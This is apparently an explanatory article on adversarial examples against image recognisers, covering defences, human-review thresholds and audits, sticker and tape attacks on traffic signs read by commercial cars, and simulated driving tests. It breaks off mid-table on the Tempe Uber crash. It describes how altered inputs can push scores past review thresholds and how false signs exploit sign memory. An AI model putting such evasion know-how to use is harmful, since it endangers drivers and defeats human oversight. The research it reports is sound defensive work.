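# Deliberately Altered Inputs and Automated Recognition Systems That Act Without Human Review

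## How a recognition error becomes a security flaw

A recogniser is a computer model that has learned from examples to assign an input to a class, such as "stop sign", "banned image" or "fraudulent payment", or to give it a score. An altered input, which researchers call an adversarial example, is one that somebody has deliberately changed so that a recogniser gets it wrong. Recognisers also make many mistakes on unaltered inputs, and many of those are harmless, such as when a photo album labels a dog as a cat. An error becomes a security flaw when the recogniser's output triggers an action without human review, because anyone who can cause the error can then cause the action.

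### From input to action

The recogniser gives each input a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well it fits a class. The system acts if the score is higher than a threshold its operators set beforehand.

Say a car approaches a junction. Its camera delivers an image, the recogniser scores part of that image at 0.97 for "stop sign", the threshold is 0.5, and the car brakes. Or someone uploads a beach photograph to a social network: the score for nudity is 0.04, far below the threshold, and the picture goes up. Or a shopper pays by card, the fraud model returns 0.91, and the bank declines the payment. (These numbers are invented.)

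Such a system can fail in two ways. In a missed detection, the recogniser fails to report something that is there, so a car drives through a junction where it should stop, or a stolen card works. In a false alarm, it reports something that is not there, and an honest customer's card is declined. Operators can move the threshold to make one error less frequent, but the other then becomes more frequent. Moving the threshold helps little against an altered input, because the alteration changes the score that the system compares with the threshold.

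A wrong score does not by itself cause harm. A car receives many images of the same sign as it approaches, and it may also have a map. An altered input that fools the recogniser in isolation (model-level success) may therefore not change what the whole product does (system-level success). Some researchers have simulated whole cars to test whether it does.

### What counts as an altered input

Write x for the original input, y for its true class and f(x) for the class that the recogniser assigns. Then x′ is an altered input if

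d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where d measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is a stated limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the same two conditions, and for small photographs they use the most common limit, 8/255. Each colour value in a digital picture runs from 0 to 255, so under this limit no value may move by more than 8 steps, about 3% of the range. People often cannot see the difference.

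The formula depends on the small change leaving the true class unchanged, which it usually does. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people altered pictures that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of altered pictures no longer fit their original label. The formula counts these cases as machine errors, even though a person would get them wrong too.

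Distance from the original input is a debatable basis for defining adversarial examples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable to a person but counts as a large change by the usual measures. They prefer to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Their definition is better for security because real attackers don't have to stay within a distance limit. Researchers keep the narrower definition, which sets such a limit, because it gives them something to measure.

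### The papers of 2013 to 2016

The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and studies of spam filters from 2004. It drew wide attention after a finding about image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported that, for every network and sample they studied, they could find a nearly identical picture that the network got wrong. In one demonstration, the network labelled every altered photograph in a random selection "ostrich".

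Two of their results bear directly on security. Many altered inputs made for one network also fooled another, even one trained on a separate set of examples. The errors also had little to do with ordinary noise. The recogniser still got 51% of handwritten digits right when the researchers added so much random noise that people could hardly read them, but it got none right after far smaller deliberate changes.

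A computer security group made the same discovery independently that year. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated evasion as a test that designers should run before trusting a classifier with a sensitive job. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, dates from 2013, but they posted it online later.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A picture consists of thousands of numbers, and a recogniser adds up evidence from all of them, so thousands of changes that are each too small to matter alone can together change the score substantially. On this account, the weakness comes from how simply the models respond to their inputs, and the researchers showed that even very plain models share it. Until then, the altered pictures had gone into the computer as files. *Adversarial examples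 in the physical world* (2016) reported that a significant fraction of altered pictures still fooled an image recogniser that received them through a phone camera.

In a report for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on such attacks published between 2021 and July 2024. They classify attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's aim, control and knowledge. Poisoning corrupts a model during training, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. Altered inputs are a form of evasion, which makes a model give wrong answers after it has gone into service. The attacker needs control over the input but no access to the company's computers. Keeping the model secret is also weak protection, because Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who know nothing of its inner workings and learn enough by sending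 it inputs and reading the answers.

### What defences achieve now

The best-studied defence is adversarial training. During training, the developer's software searches for the alteration of each picture, within the limit ε, that causes the model's largest error. It then adjusts the model to label the altered picture correctly, and repeats the search against the adjusted model. This minimises the average of the worst errors within ε of each picture, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error on unaltered pictures. Most of this work concerns images, though developers can train a fraud model on altered payment records in much the same way.

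Researchers measure how well a model withstands altered inputs by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports robust accuracy beside ordinary accuracy. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "truck" and "ship", and lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range.

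| Model (ten classes) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The model in the top row identifies almost 95 in 100 pictures correctly, but none once an attacker can alter them, and the first column does not show this weakness. The leading model, which Bartoldson and colleagues built, does much better but still fails on about a quarter of the pictures under attack. On a harder version of the test with 100 classes, RobustBench lists the leading model at 75.22% ordinary accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

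Even these figures may be too high. Nobody can try every possible alteration, so testers run a fixed set of strong attacks and count the inputs the model still recognises correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues note, this gives an upper limit on the true value. A rival model on the league table scored 75.28% under the standard test but 73.10% under stronger attacks. Results also depend on the choice of ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied this limit and found that the ranking of nearly every defence changed. A single robust accuracy figure applies to only one value of ε, and an attacker may use a different one.

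Progress at the top of the table seems to have stalled, or at least moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that the table's newest model dated from 2024. Bunzel was mainly concerned with how much everyday accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The best normally trained model reaches 99.50%, while the table's leader reaches 93.68% and so makes about twelve times as many ordinary mistakes. The table shows a gap of only about a point because the normal model it lists is an old one. Across the 98 adversarially trained models in this test, the average loss against the best normal model was 12 percentage points. Part of that gap reflects newer designs rather than the defence, and against models of the same or a similar design the loss was 7.6 points. A company that seldom meets attackers would accept lower accuracy every day in exchange for protection it seldom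 uses.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each step typically takes about nine times as much as an ordinary training step, and their leading model needed 300 million synthetic pictures. They projected that robust accuracy on this test would level off near 90%, roughly their estimate of human performance, because some altered pictures no longer match their labels. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading chips. This estimate is a reason to develop better methods, but it is little guide to what those methods might achieve.

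Vassilev and colleagues list two other types of defence that have remained effective. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input and returns the most likely answer. This mathematically guarantees that small enough changes will not alter the answer, though usually for only some inputs. Formal verification proves that no alteration within the limit can succeed, but the proofs require too much computation for large networks. Many other proposals have failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that defeated thirteen defences.

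### Why average accuracy does not measure security

A recogniser that is right 99% of the time makes 10,000 errors on a million inputs. Those errors are scattered over all sorts of pictures or payments, and hardly anyone can profit from them. But an attacker needs only one error, as long as they can repeat it.

The attack would not be obvious from the operator's accuracy statistics. Suppose a recogniser gets 990,000 of a million ordinary inputs right, and an attacker finds one alteration that works and uses it 1,000 times. The recogniser's overall accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 98.9%, even though every one of the attacker's attempts succeeds.

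Test sets miss these errors because they contain naturally occurring inputs. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that altered inputs lie in "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely finds. More recent work suggests that the pockets are everywhere. Salvatore and colleagues studied all the images that a normally trained network would assign to a given class with more than 90% confidence. A tiny photograph is made up of 3,072 numbers, so images of that size can vary in 3,072 independent directions. The set varied in about 3,060 of them, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of the same thing. A set that fills so much of the space passes close to almost any picture. Most of the images in it would look like noise to a person. The problem was smaller in the most robust networks they examined, but it persisted.

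Robust accuracy is a better guide, but it is still an average. It describes an attacker who must start from a randomly drawn picture, a restriction that Gilmer and colleagues found hard to reconcile with real attacks. The leading model in the table has a known weakness on about 26 pictures in 100, and someone who wants to get any one of fifty banned images past a filter can try all fifty and use whichever one works.

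### Where a person can step in

If the recogniser cannot be made reliable, protection depends on the rest of the system, and above all on whether a person reviews the recogniser's output before it causes damage.

The strictest arrangement is review before action, in which a person checks the recogniser's result before the system does anything. It also takes the most staff time, about 2,800 hours for a million cases at ten seconds each. Card payments can be held only briefly for review, and a car about to enter a junction has no time for it.

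Many operators review only uncertain cases and let the system handle the rest. Others let the system act first, and a person reviews a case only if someone appeals. Appeals work tolerably for false alarms, because the owner of a deleted photograph knows what happened and has a reason to object. They work badly for missed detections, because the person who got a banned image past the system will not report it, so other people have to find it and report it. Some systems have no human review of individual decisions.

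Sending only uncertain cases to human reviewers is a sensible compromise for accidental errors, but it can fail when someone deliberately alters an input so that the system misclassifies it with high confidence. Suppose an image filter publishes uploads that score below 0.2, removes those that score above 0.8, and sends the rest to a reviewer. A banned image scores 0.93 in its original form, so the filter removes it. If someone alters it clumsily and the score drops to 0.55, a reviewer recognizes it and deletes it. But if a better alteration brings the score down to 0.08, the filter publishes the image without a reviewer seeing it. An alteration can also raise a harmless picture's score from 0.10 to 0.91, causing the filter to remove it without review.

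An input goes to a reviewer only when the recogniser's confidence is low, so a confident error is never reviewed. Confident errors are common among altered inputs. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, a normally trained model got 89.4% of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the average confidence of the remaining errors was still 81.4%, which is above a 0.8 threshold for review.

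Widening the range of scores sent to human review helps somewhat. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, a person would see the image that scored 0.08, and the attacker would have to push the score a little lower to avoid review. Reviewers would also see a great many innocent uploads. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust models are only 60% to 70% confident on pictures they classify correctly, while ordinary models often exceed 95%. An operator who switched to a robust model without changing the thresholds could therefore flood the reviewers with images.

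A review queue can catch some deliberately altered inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector sent inputs it had classified with low confidence to security analysts, and among 4,600 of these the researchers identified 100 that attackers had deliberately altered. The attackers had used simple image edits rather than the optimised changes used in laboratory research. The queue does not show how many altered inputs the detector accepted with high confidence, because those were not sent for review.

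### Audits and second signals

The usual remedy is a random audit, in which reviewers also check a small random sample of the cases that the system handled with confidence. An attacker cannot avoid the audit by lowering the score, because the score does not affect which cases are selected. Auditing 1% of a million uploads means 10,000 extra reviews, or about 28 hours at ten seconds each, which is easily manageable for a large company. But audits find patterns and rarely catch single events. If an attacker uses an alteration once, a 1% audit has a 1% chance of catching it. The chance of at least one catch rises to 63% after 100 uses and 95% after 300, but by then most of the 300 have already had their effect. That may be acceptable for spam or small frauds, but it is clearly unacceptable for a car at a junction.

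The other remedy is a second signal that the same alteration does not affect. Another recogniser is less independent than it looks, because altered inputs carry over between models. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digits altered to fool one model on other models, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. A different kind of signal is safer, such as a map that records a stop sign at the junction, the history of the account that uploads the picture, or a code that the bank sends to the cardholder's phone.

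Adding a second signal takes money and time, and designers must decide what the system does when the two signals disagree. A bank and a carmaker could reasonably decide differently. Suppose each of two independent signals raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent cases and misses 10% of guilty ones. If the system acts when either signal fires, it misses only 1% of guilty cases, but the false alarm rate almost doubles, to about 2%. If it acts only when both fire, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but it misses 19% of guilty cases.

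### When nobody is looking

Early research emphasized alterations too small for people to see, and later research has kept that emphasis. But invisibility only matters if someone is there to notice the change. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input that people could not tell from the original, and they found no convincing example. Attackers seldom need subtlety, though it can help them deny an attack or keep it going for longer.

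In their example, a pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. Viewers will notice if the picture has odd borders or looks refilmed from a television, but they won't mind because they want to see the fight, so the pirate only has to fool the filter. Crude methods work against identity checks too. US federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me as part of a 2.5-million-dollar unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues list the case among real-world evasions.

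A human observer catches errors and also limits what an attacker can try. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a building where cameras check every face against a list of banned people. If there are no guards at the entrance, an intruder can wear anything that keeps the match score low, but if there are guards, the disguise must also look like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face.

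## Altered traffic signs tested on commercial cars

Traffic signs stand in public places, so anyone can alter one without going near the cars that will read it. This made them the standard example of an altered input that could hurt someone. For years, researchers tested altered signs almost entirely on recognition systems they had built or downloaded themselves. When a team later compared several commercial cars, most of the alterations had no effect, but a few worked every time.

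### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues carried out the best-known study, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, formally published in 2018). They put stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign and tested it on a recogniser trained on the 17 most common US signs. In still photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, the recogniser labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car, and the recogniser made the same mistake in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled. A second recogniser, trained mainly on German signs, misread a sign with stickers designed for that recogniser in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

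In the still photographs, the recogniser's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%. A system with a confidence threshold of 80% would have ignored all of those readings, but it would also have missed the stop sign.

The researchers tested the stickers on two recognisers they had built themselves, not on software from a real car, and they knew everything about both recognisers when they designed the stickers. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the recogniser. When they cropped more loosely, the first recogniser gave the intended wrong answer about 70% of the time.

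### The dispute of 2017

Researchers were already arguing about whether such results matter for a moving car. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues pointed out in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a sign from many distances, and they argued that an alteration works only from some of them. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At the shorter distance, one type of alteration cut the share of signs the recogniser found from 65% to 29%. At the longer distance, it made almost no difference (27% against 28%).

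This was weak evidence for such a confident title. At the longer distance, the recogniser also missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so the alteration could have hidden only the remaining 28%. Another alteration worked better from farther away, where the recogniser found 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the unaltered ones. The alterations tested came from methods that did not account for distance.

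Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI, showing pictures that fooled a recogniser across a range of sizes and angles. An ordinary altered picture had stopped working when enlarged by just 0.2%, so the sceptics were right about the examples they had, but they had wrongly expected that nobody would make better ones. According to Quartz, Nicolas Papernot, another researcher in the field, had predicted much the same result as Athalye's.

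The sceptics' second, better objection was that cars need detectors, not just classifiers. A classifier names the sign in a picture it is given, but a detector must first find the sign in a whole street scene, and the box it draws around the sign is seldom exact. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the sticker study's pictures and videos through two widely used detectors, and both found the altered signs about as well as the unaltered ones (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*).

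The qualifier "currently" was needed, because in December 2017 three of the same four researchers reported altered signs that did fool both detectors, though only with large changes (Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). The team that made the stickers extended its attack to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). So neither movement nor the harder task of detection inherently protects a recogniser. Both teams tested research models, however, and a carmaker's camera system might behave differently.

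### A speed limit misread by a Tesla

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a report by the security company McAfee, describes 18 months of work that ended with tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera from Mobileye, whose systems were in more than 40 million vehicles. The researchers started with computed patterns like those in the academic papers, and these worked on the cars. They then found that one small mark on a 35 mph sign was enough to make the camera read it as 85 mph. Many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered.

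These Teslas could set their cruise control to the speed limit that the camera had read. With the altered sign ahead, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the researcher at the wheel braked well before it reached that speed. This happened only when the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, and seemingly only with the first version of the feature. Switching it on told the car to follow the sign, but the driver could do this without looking at the number on the display, so it hardly counted as human review before the car acted.

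McAfee informed Tesla of its findings on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published them in February 2020. It reported that both companies were grateful but had no plans to fix the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said that newer versions dealt with the problem. McAfee tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest camera and found no misreading, but described this testing as very limited.

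Mobileye also gave Bloomberg a statement, reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020). The company argued that the same alteration could fool human drivers and that it had designed the system to assist a driver. It added that self-driving cars would use crowd-sourced maps as well as the camera. Tesla did not answer Bloomberg's emails. It had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and according to McAfee its newest cars did not appear to read traffic signs.

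The comparison with human drivers is not very convincing, because a driver who misread the sign would probably still find 85 mph an absurd limit for that road, while the cruise control accepted it. The map is a better answer because it gives the car a second signal. At the time, Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of threat research, thought it quite unlikely that anyone would use the trick before cars drove themselves. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, was more worried because an attacker needs access only to the world outside the car, not to its computers.

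### Thirty tests on four car models

McAfee's result applied to one generation of one supplier's camera. Two academic teams had also each tried their attacks on a single commercial car model, which one team did not name. The first large comparison came in February 2025, when Wang, Xie and colleagues presented *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

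The researchers tested four vehicle models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. At least 13 of those 15 brands sell cars with a sign-reading camera. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the country in 2023, whereas earlier tests had covered at most 3.8%. They name five brands and say that four of them are in the study, but they do not identify the cars.

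Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks: the 2018 version of the stickers, one from 2019 by Zhao and colleagues, and one from 2022 by Jia and colleagues. Only these attacks had hidden a real sign from recognisers they were not designed for. The team needed that property because carmakers keep their software secret, so outsiders have to prepare the alteration on a publicly available detector and hope it also works on the car. Before testing the cars, the team checked its copies of the attacks against the original results. The copies scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers, so poor copying does not explain what happened on the cars.

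The tests used STOP signs and 25 mph signs, which usually stand in residential areas and near schools. They took place on the roof of a parking structure, where nobody else was present and the altered signs couldn't be seen from public roads. In every test, the aim was to hide a real sign from the car's recognition system.

The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. The alteration had no effect in 28 of them, and in the other two the car never showed the sign. The attacks' average success rate was therefore 6.67%. In the original papers, the same three attacks succeeded against unfamiliar recognisers 51.6% of the time on average.

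That average covers rates of 18.9% for the 2018 stickers, 46.1% for the 2019 attack and 89.8% for the 2022 one. These rates poorly predicted which attacks would work on the cars. In one of the two successful combinations, the original paper had reported a rate below 20%, which matches only the stickers. Jia and colleagues had reported success on an unnamed model of commercial car, but Wang and colleagues found that this did not generalise to the cars they tested.

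The 6.67% figure reflects some functions that failed reliably and others that did not fail. It does not mean that each car misses an altered sign about one time in fifteen. The result is probably reassuring for most of these cars, at least against these attacks, but an attacker needs only a function that fails reliably.

### What the display leaves to the driver

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car did not show the driver the correct sign. This is system-level success against sign recognition, but it is not evidence of how the car would drive, since planning and control modules can override the camera.

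In a car where the display is only an aid, the driver still has to read the roadside sign, which remains legible to a person after the alteration. An attentive driver would stop at the junction and might never notice that the display was blank. The danger is greater for a driver who is distracted or has learned to depend on the display. A missing symbol is also harder to notice than a false one, because a false symbol appears on the display and the driver can look up and see that there is no such sign.

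Some cars respond to signs automatically, so if a car misreads one, the driver has to notice and correct the error in time. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in a little over two seconds.

### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang and colleagues looked for something in the cars that might explain the low success rate, and found a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed that position. In one experiment, described in their conference slides, they showed a car a STOP sign for one second and then hid it. The system still had the sign in memory 60 seconds later. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically keeps a result for less than three seconds.

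The design makes sense on a real road, where a lorry may block the view of a sign that the car has already detected. Because a single detection puts a sign into memory, a false sign has to be detected only once, while an alteration meant to hide a real sign has to work throughout the car's approach.

Suppose the car gets ten looks. If an alteration hides the sign with a probability of 90% at each look, the probability that it works at all ten is

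0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Now suppose that a false sign fools the recogniser with a probability of only 10% at each look. The probability that it works at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

So the attack that succeeds at nine looks in ten fails overall about two times in three, and the one that fails at nine looks in ten succeeds overall about two times in three. The gap depends on the number of looks:

| Looks | Sign hidden throughout (90% per look) | False sign stored (10% per look) |
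|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

This arithmetic assumes that the looks are independent, but real looks are not. Two frames taken a moment apart show nearly the same picture, so an alteration that works in one will usually work in the next. If all ten looks always gave the same result, the hidden sign would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%, the same as with a single look. Real cars lie somewhere between this case and the independent one.

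An alteration's average success rate across distances can overstate how well it hides a sign and understate how well it creates a false one. If an alteration always hides a sign from far away but never from close up, its average may be 50%, but the sign still appears on the display because the car detects it at close range. A false sign that the car detects only from far away may also average 50%, but it appears on the display on every approach.

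Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the success rates per look are equal, showing a false sign is always at least as likely to succeed as hiding a real one, because hiding has to work at every look and a false sign has to work only once. With five looks and a 50% chance at each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and a false sign about 97%.

### Earlier success claims recalculated

The team turned this reasoning into two new measures and applied them to the older attacks. They divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure the attack's success rate f on each. If the car gets m looks in all, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is

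H = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n),

and the probability that a false sign gets into memory is

A = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n).

The number of looks is m = d/(vt), where d is the length of the approach, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. A faster car gets fewer looks at the sign, which helps someone trying to hide it.

The researchers printed the alterations, measured their effect outdoors over the last 30 metres before a STOP sign, and compared the usual average with the new measures. "Known" means that the attacker had designed the alteration for the recogniser under test, and "unfamiliar" means that the alteration had to work on recognisers it was not designed for.

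| Attack | Recogniser | Average success per look | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 2018 stickers | Known | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Hiding, 2019 | Known | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Hiding, 2022 | Known | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Hiding, mean of all three | Unfamiliar | 39.1% | 12.6% |
| False sign, 2019 | Known | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| False sign, 2019 | Unfamiliar | 31.7% | 64.2% |

Once the car's memory of signs is counted, two of the three hiding attacks have almost no effect, even though the attacker knew the recogniser. The 2022 attack, for example, worked 88.9% of the time within five metres of the sign but only 3.1% of the time between 15 and 20 metres, so the car has a good chance of storing the sign in that stretch alone. In the 2019 work, the hiding attack looks three times as strong as the false sign by the usual average, but the false sign is about twice as strong when memory is counted.

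Under the new measures, some technical improvements also appear to add little. One refinement raised the average success rate of a false sign from 67.6% to 82.8% when memory was ignored, but only from 98.2% to 100% when it was taken into account.

These percentages are much more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting what a particular car will do. Nobody outside the companies knows t exactly. The researchers found that it was at most one second, so they averaged their results over values from 0.05 seconds to one second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. Across those values, the number of looks the car gets over 30 metres ranges from about two to about 54. An alteration with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each look would hide it for the whole distance 81% of the time with two looks and 0.3% of the time with 54. The formulas also assume that the looks are independent.

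Wang and colleagues point out that their calculated rate for unfamiliar recognisers, 12.6%, is close to the 6.67% they saw on the cars, and they suggest that memory may be a major reason for the poor results there. The agreement supports this only weakly, because 6.67% is two successes in 30 combinations, and one fewer would have given 3.3% and one more 10%. The results also fit poorly with an explanation based on chance at each look. Successes would then be scattered across repeated runs, but the cars showed either complete failure or no effect. Most of the alterations may never have fooled those cars' recognisers, in which case memory had nothing to correct.

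### False signs on production cars

The tests on the four cars tried only to hide signs, so the claim that faking signs is easier than hiding them rested on research models. In a UC Irvine (2025) statement, lead author Ningfei Wang said that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. In the same statement, the university announced that stickers could confuse self-driving vehicles and mentioned Waymo's driverless taxis, but the researchers tested ordinary consumer cars and watched their displays.

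A later paper with some of the same authors, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025), reported tests of false signs on two production vehicles from leading brands. The researchers drove each car past an altered picture ten times per scenario while someone in the back seat watched the display. They moved the car away after every run to clear its memory. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a sign that was not there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning.

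That is much higher than the 6.67% for hidden signs, and the difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to memory. The attack was newer, the cars and signs were different, and the altered pictures, which succeeded in 83.3% of the team's physical tests on research models, would often work even on a car with no memory.

The same paper found a limit to the rule that one look is enough. In a driving simulator, the new picture made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never did. The paper attributes this mainly to range, because the simulated car recognised the older patterns only when it was too close for them to affect its decision. A false sign must therefore be recognised at least once early enough for the car to react, which the formula for A does not take into account.

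### Other models and later software

In the 28 combinations without effect, three attacks failed to hide two kinds of sign. These attacks were published between 2018 and 2022 and designed for other recognisers. An attacker who had a newer method, or who could test alterations on the car itself, might do better, so the results do not show that those cars are safe.

The results for the two successful combinations are no more general. Carmakers use different suppliers and camera generations, and McAfee found that a newer Mobileye camera read its altered sign correctly. The estimate of 33.2% is a share of sales, and it assumes that the systems in the tested models represent those in other cars. A manufacturer can also replace the recogniser in a new model or a software update, which could remove a weakness or introduce one.

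Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers of all four vehicles and left the names out of the paper to avoid exposing the companies. This was reasonable, but owners of the vulnerable model cannot learn from the study that their car is affected, and other researchers cannot retest that model to see whether its maker has fixed the fault.

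## Whether a fooled camera model changes how the car drives

The tests on commercial cars checked only what the dashboard displayed. Whether a car then brakes, steers or drives on depends on the software that processes the camera model's output. That software can discard the model's errors or make them worse. Researchers study this mostly in simulators, because running a stop sign in a real car is dangerous and a suitable test vehicle is expensive.

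### From picture to brakes

Self-driving software usually works in four stages. Perception detects and identifies objects in each image or sensor reading. Tracking links these detections over time, so that the software can treat a figure in successive images as one person walking at a certain speed. Planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage relies on the one before it, so a perception error can carry through to the brake commands, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of attacks on the perception of driverless cars.

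Tracking filters out many errors. A typical tracker starts to follow an object only after detecting it in several successive images, and drops it only after missing it in several, so a single missed detection or false alarm changes nothing. The sign memory in commercial cars works in a similar way but lasts much longer. Even if an error does produce a wrong command, a twentieth of a second of it barely changes the motion of a two-tonne car. An error changes how the car drives only if it lasts and occurs when the car is at a distance where its response is not yet settled.

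### Stop signs and pedestrians in a simulated car

Earlier studies of hidden stop signs counted the images in which a detector missed the sign, but did not test the rest of the car's driving system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), by Wang, Luo and colleagues, tested how much of the effect remained after the later stages of that system. Ningfei Wang also led the later tests on commercial cars.

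The team filmed altered signs outdoors from 45 metres down to 4, using five published pairings of an attack with a detector. They fed the detection rate at each distance into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controls, most of them taken from working driving systems. The car approached a stop sign ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph.

Tested alone, the alterations hid the sign in 5% to 71% of images, about 45% on average. But at speeds where the simulated car stopped properly for an unaltered sign, it never ran an altered one.

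At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, so it could still stop in time if it detected the sign from slightly farther away. One alteration hid the sign well from more than 20 metres away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of images. If a tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row, and each image independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of six in a row is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million.

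The earlier attacks had failed partly because their designers had not accounted for the whole car's braking and tracking, so the team redesigned the alterations with both in mind. The average violation rate then rose from zero to about 70%, though it ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed.

The older methods also did much better against pedestrians than against signs. The researchers simulated a person wearing an altered T-shirt from an earlier study, and the car hit the person in 47% of runs. With the redesigned pattern it did so in 82%. Averaged over the three detectors, the collision rates rose steeply with speed:

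| Speed | Older pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |

The claim that fooling the camera model does not change how the car drives holds only for the older altered stop signs, and only for some cars. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the brakes, one of the older sign attacks succeeded in 18% of runs at 35 mph, but never when the car braked firmly. A car travelling at that speed needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes firmly and about 36 if it brakes gently, so a gently braking car has to recognise the sign from the distances at which the alteration works best.

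The simulation may also have overstated how well the car copes with missed detections, because it dropped detections at random, image by image. Real misses come in clusters, and a cluster of misses is what makes a tracker lose a sign.

### How an error grew in Tempe

Later stages can also make a perception error worse. The best-documented case involved no altered input. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

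| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
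| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

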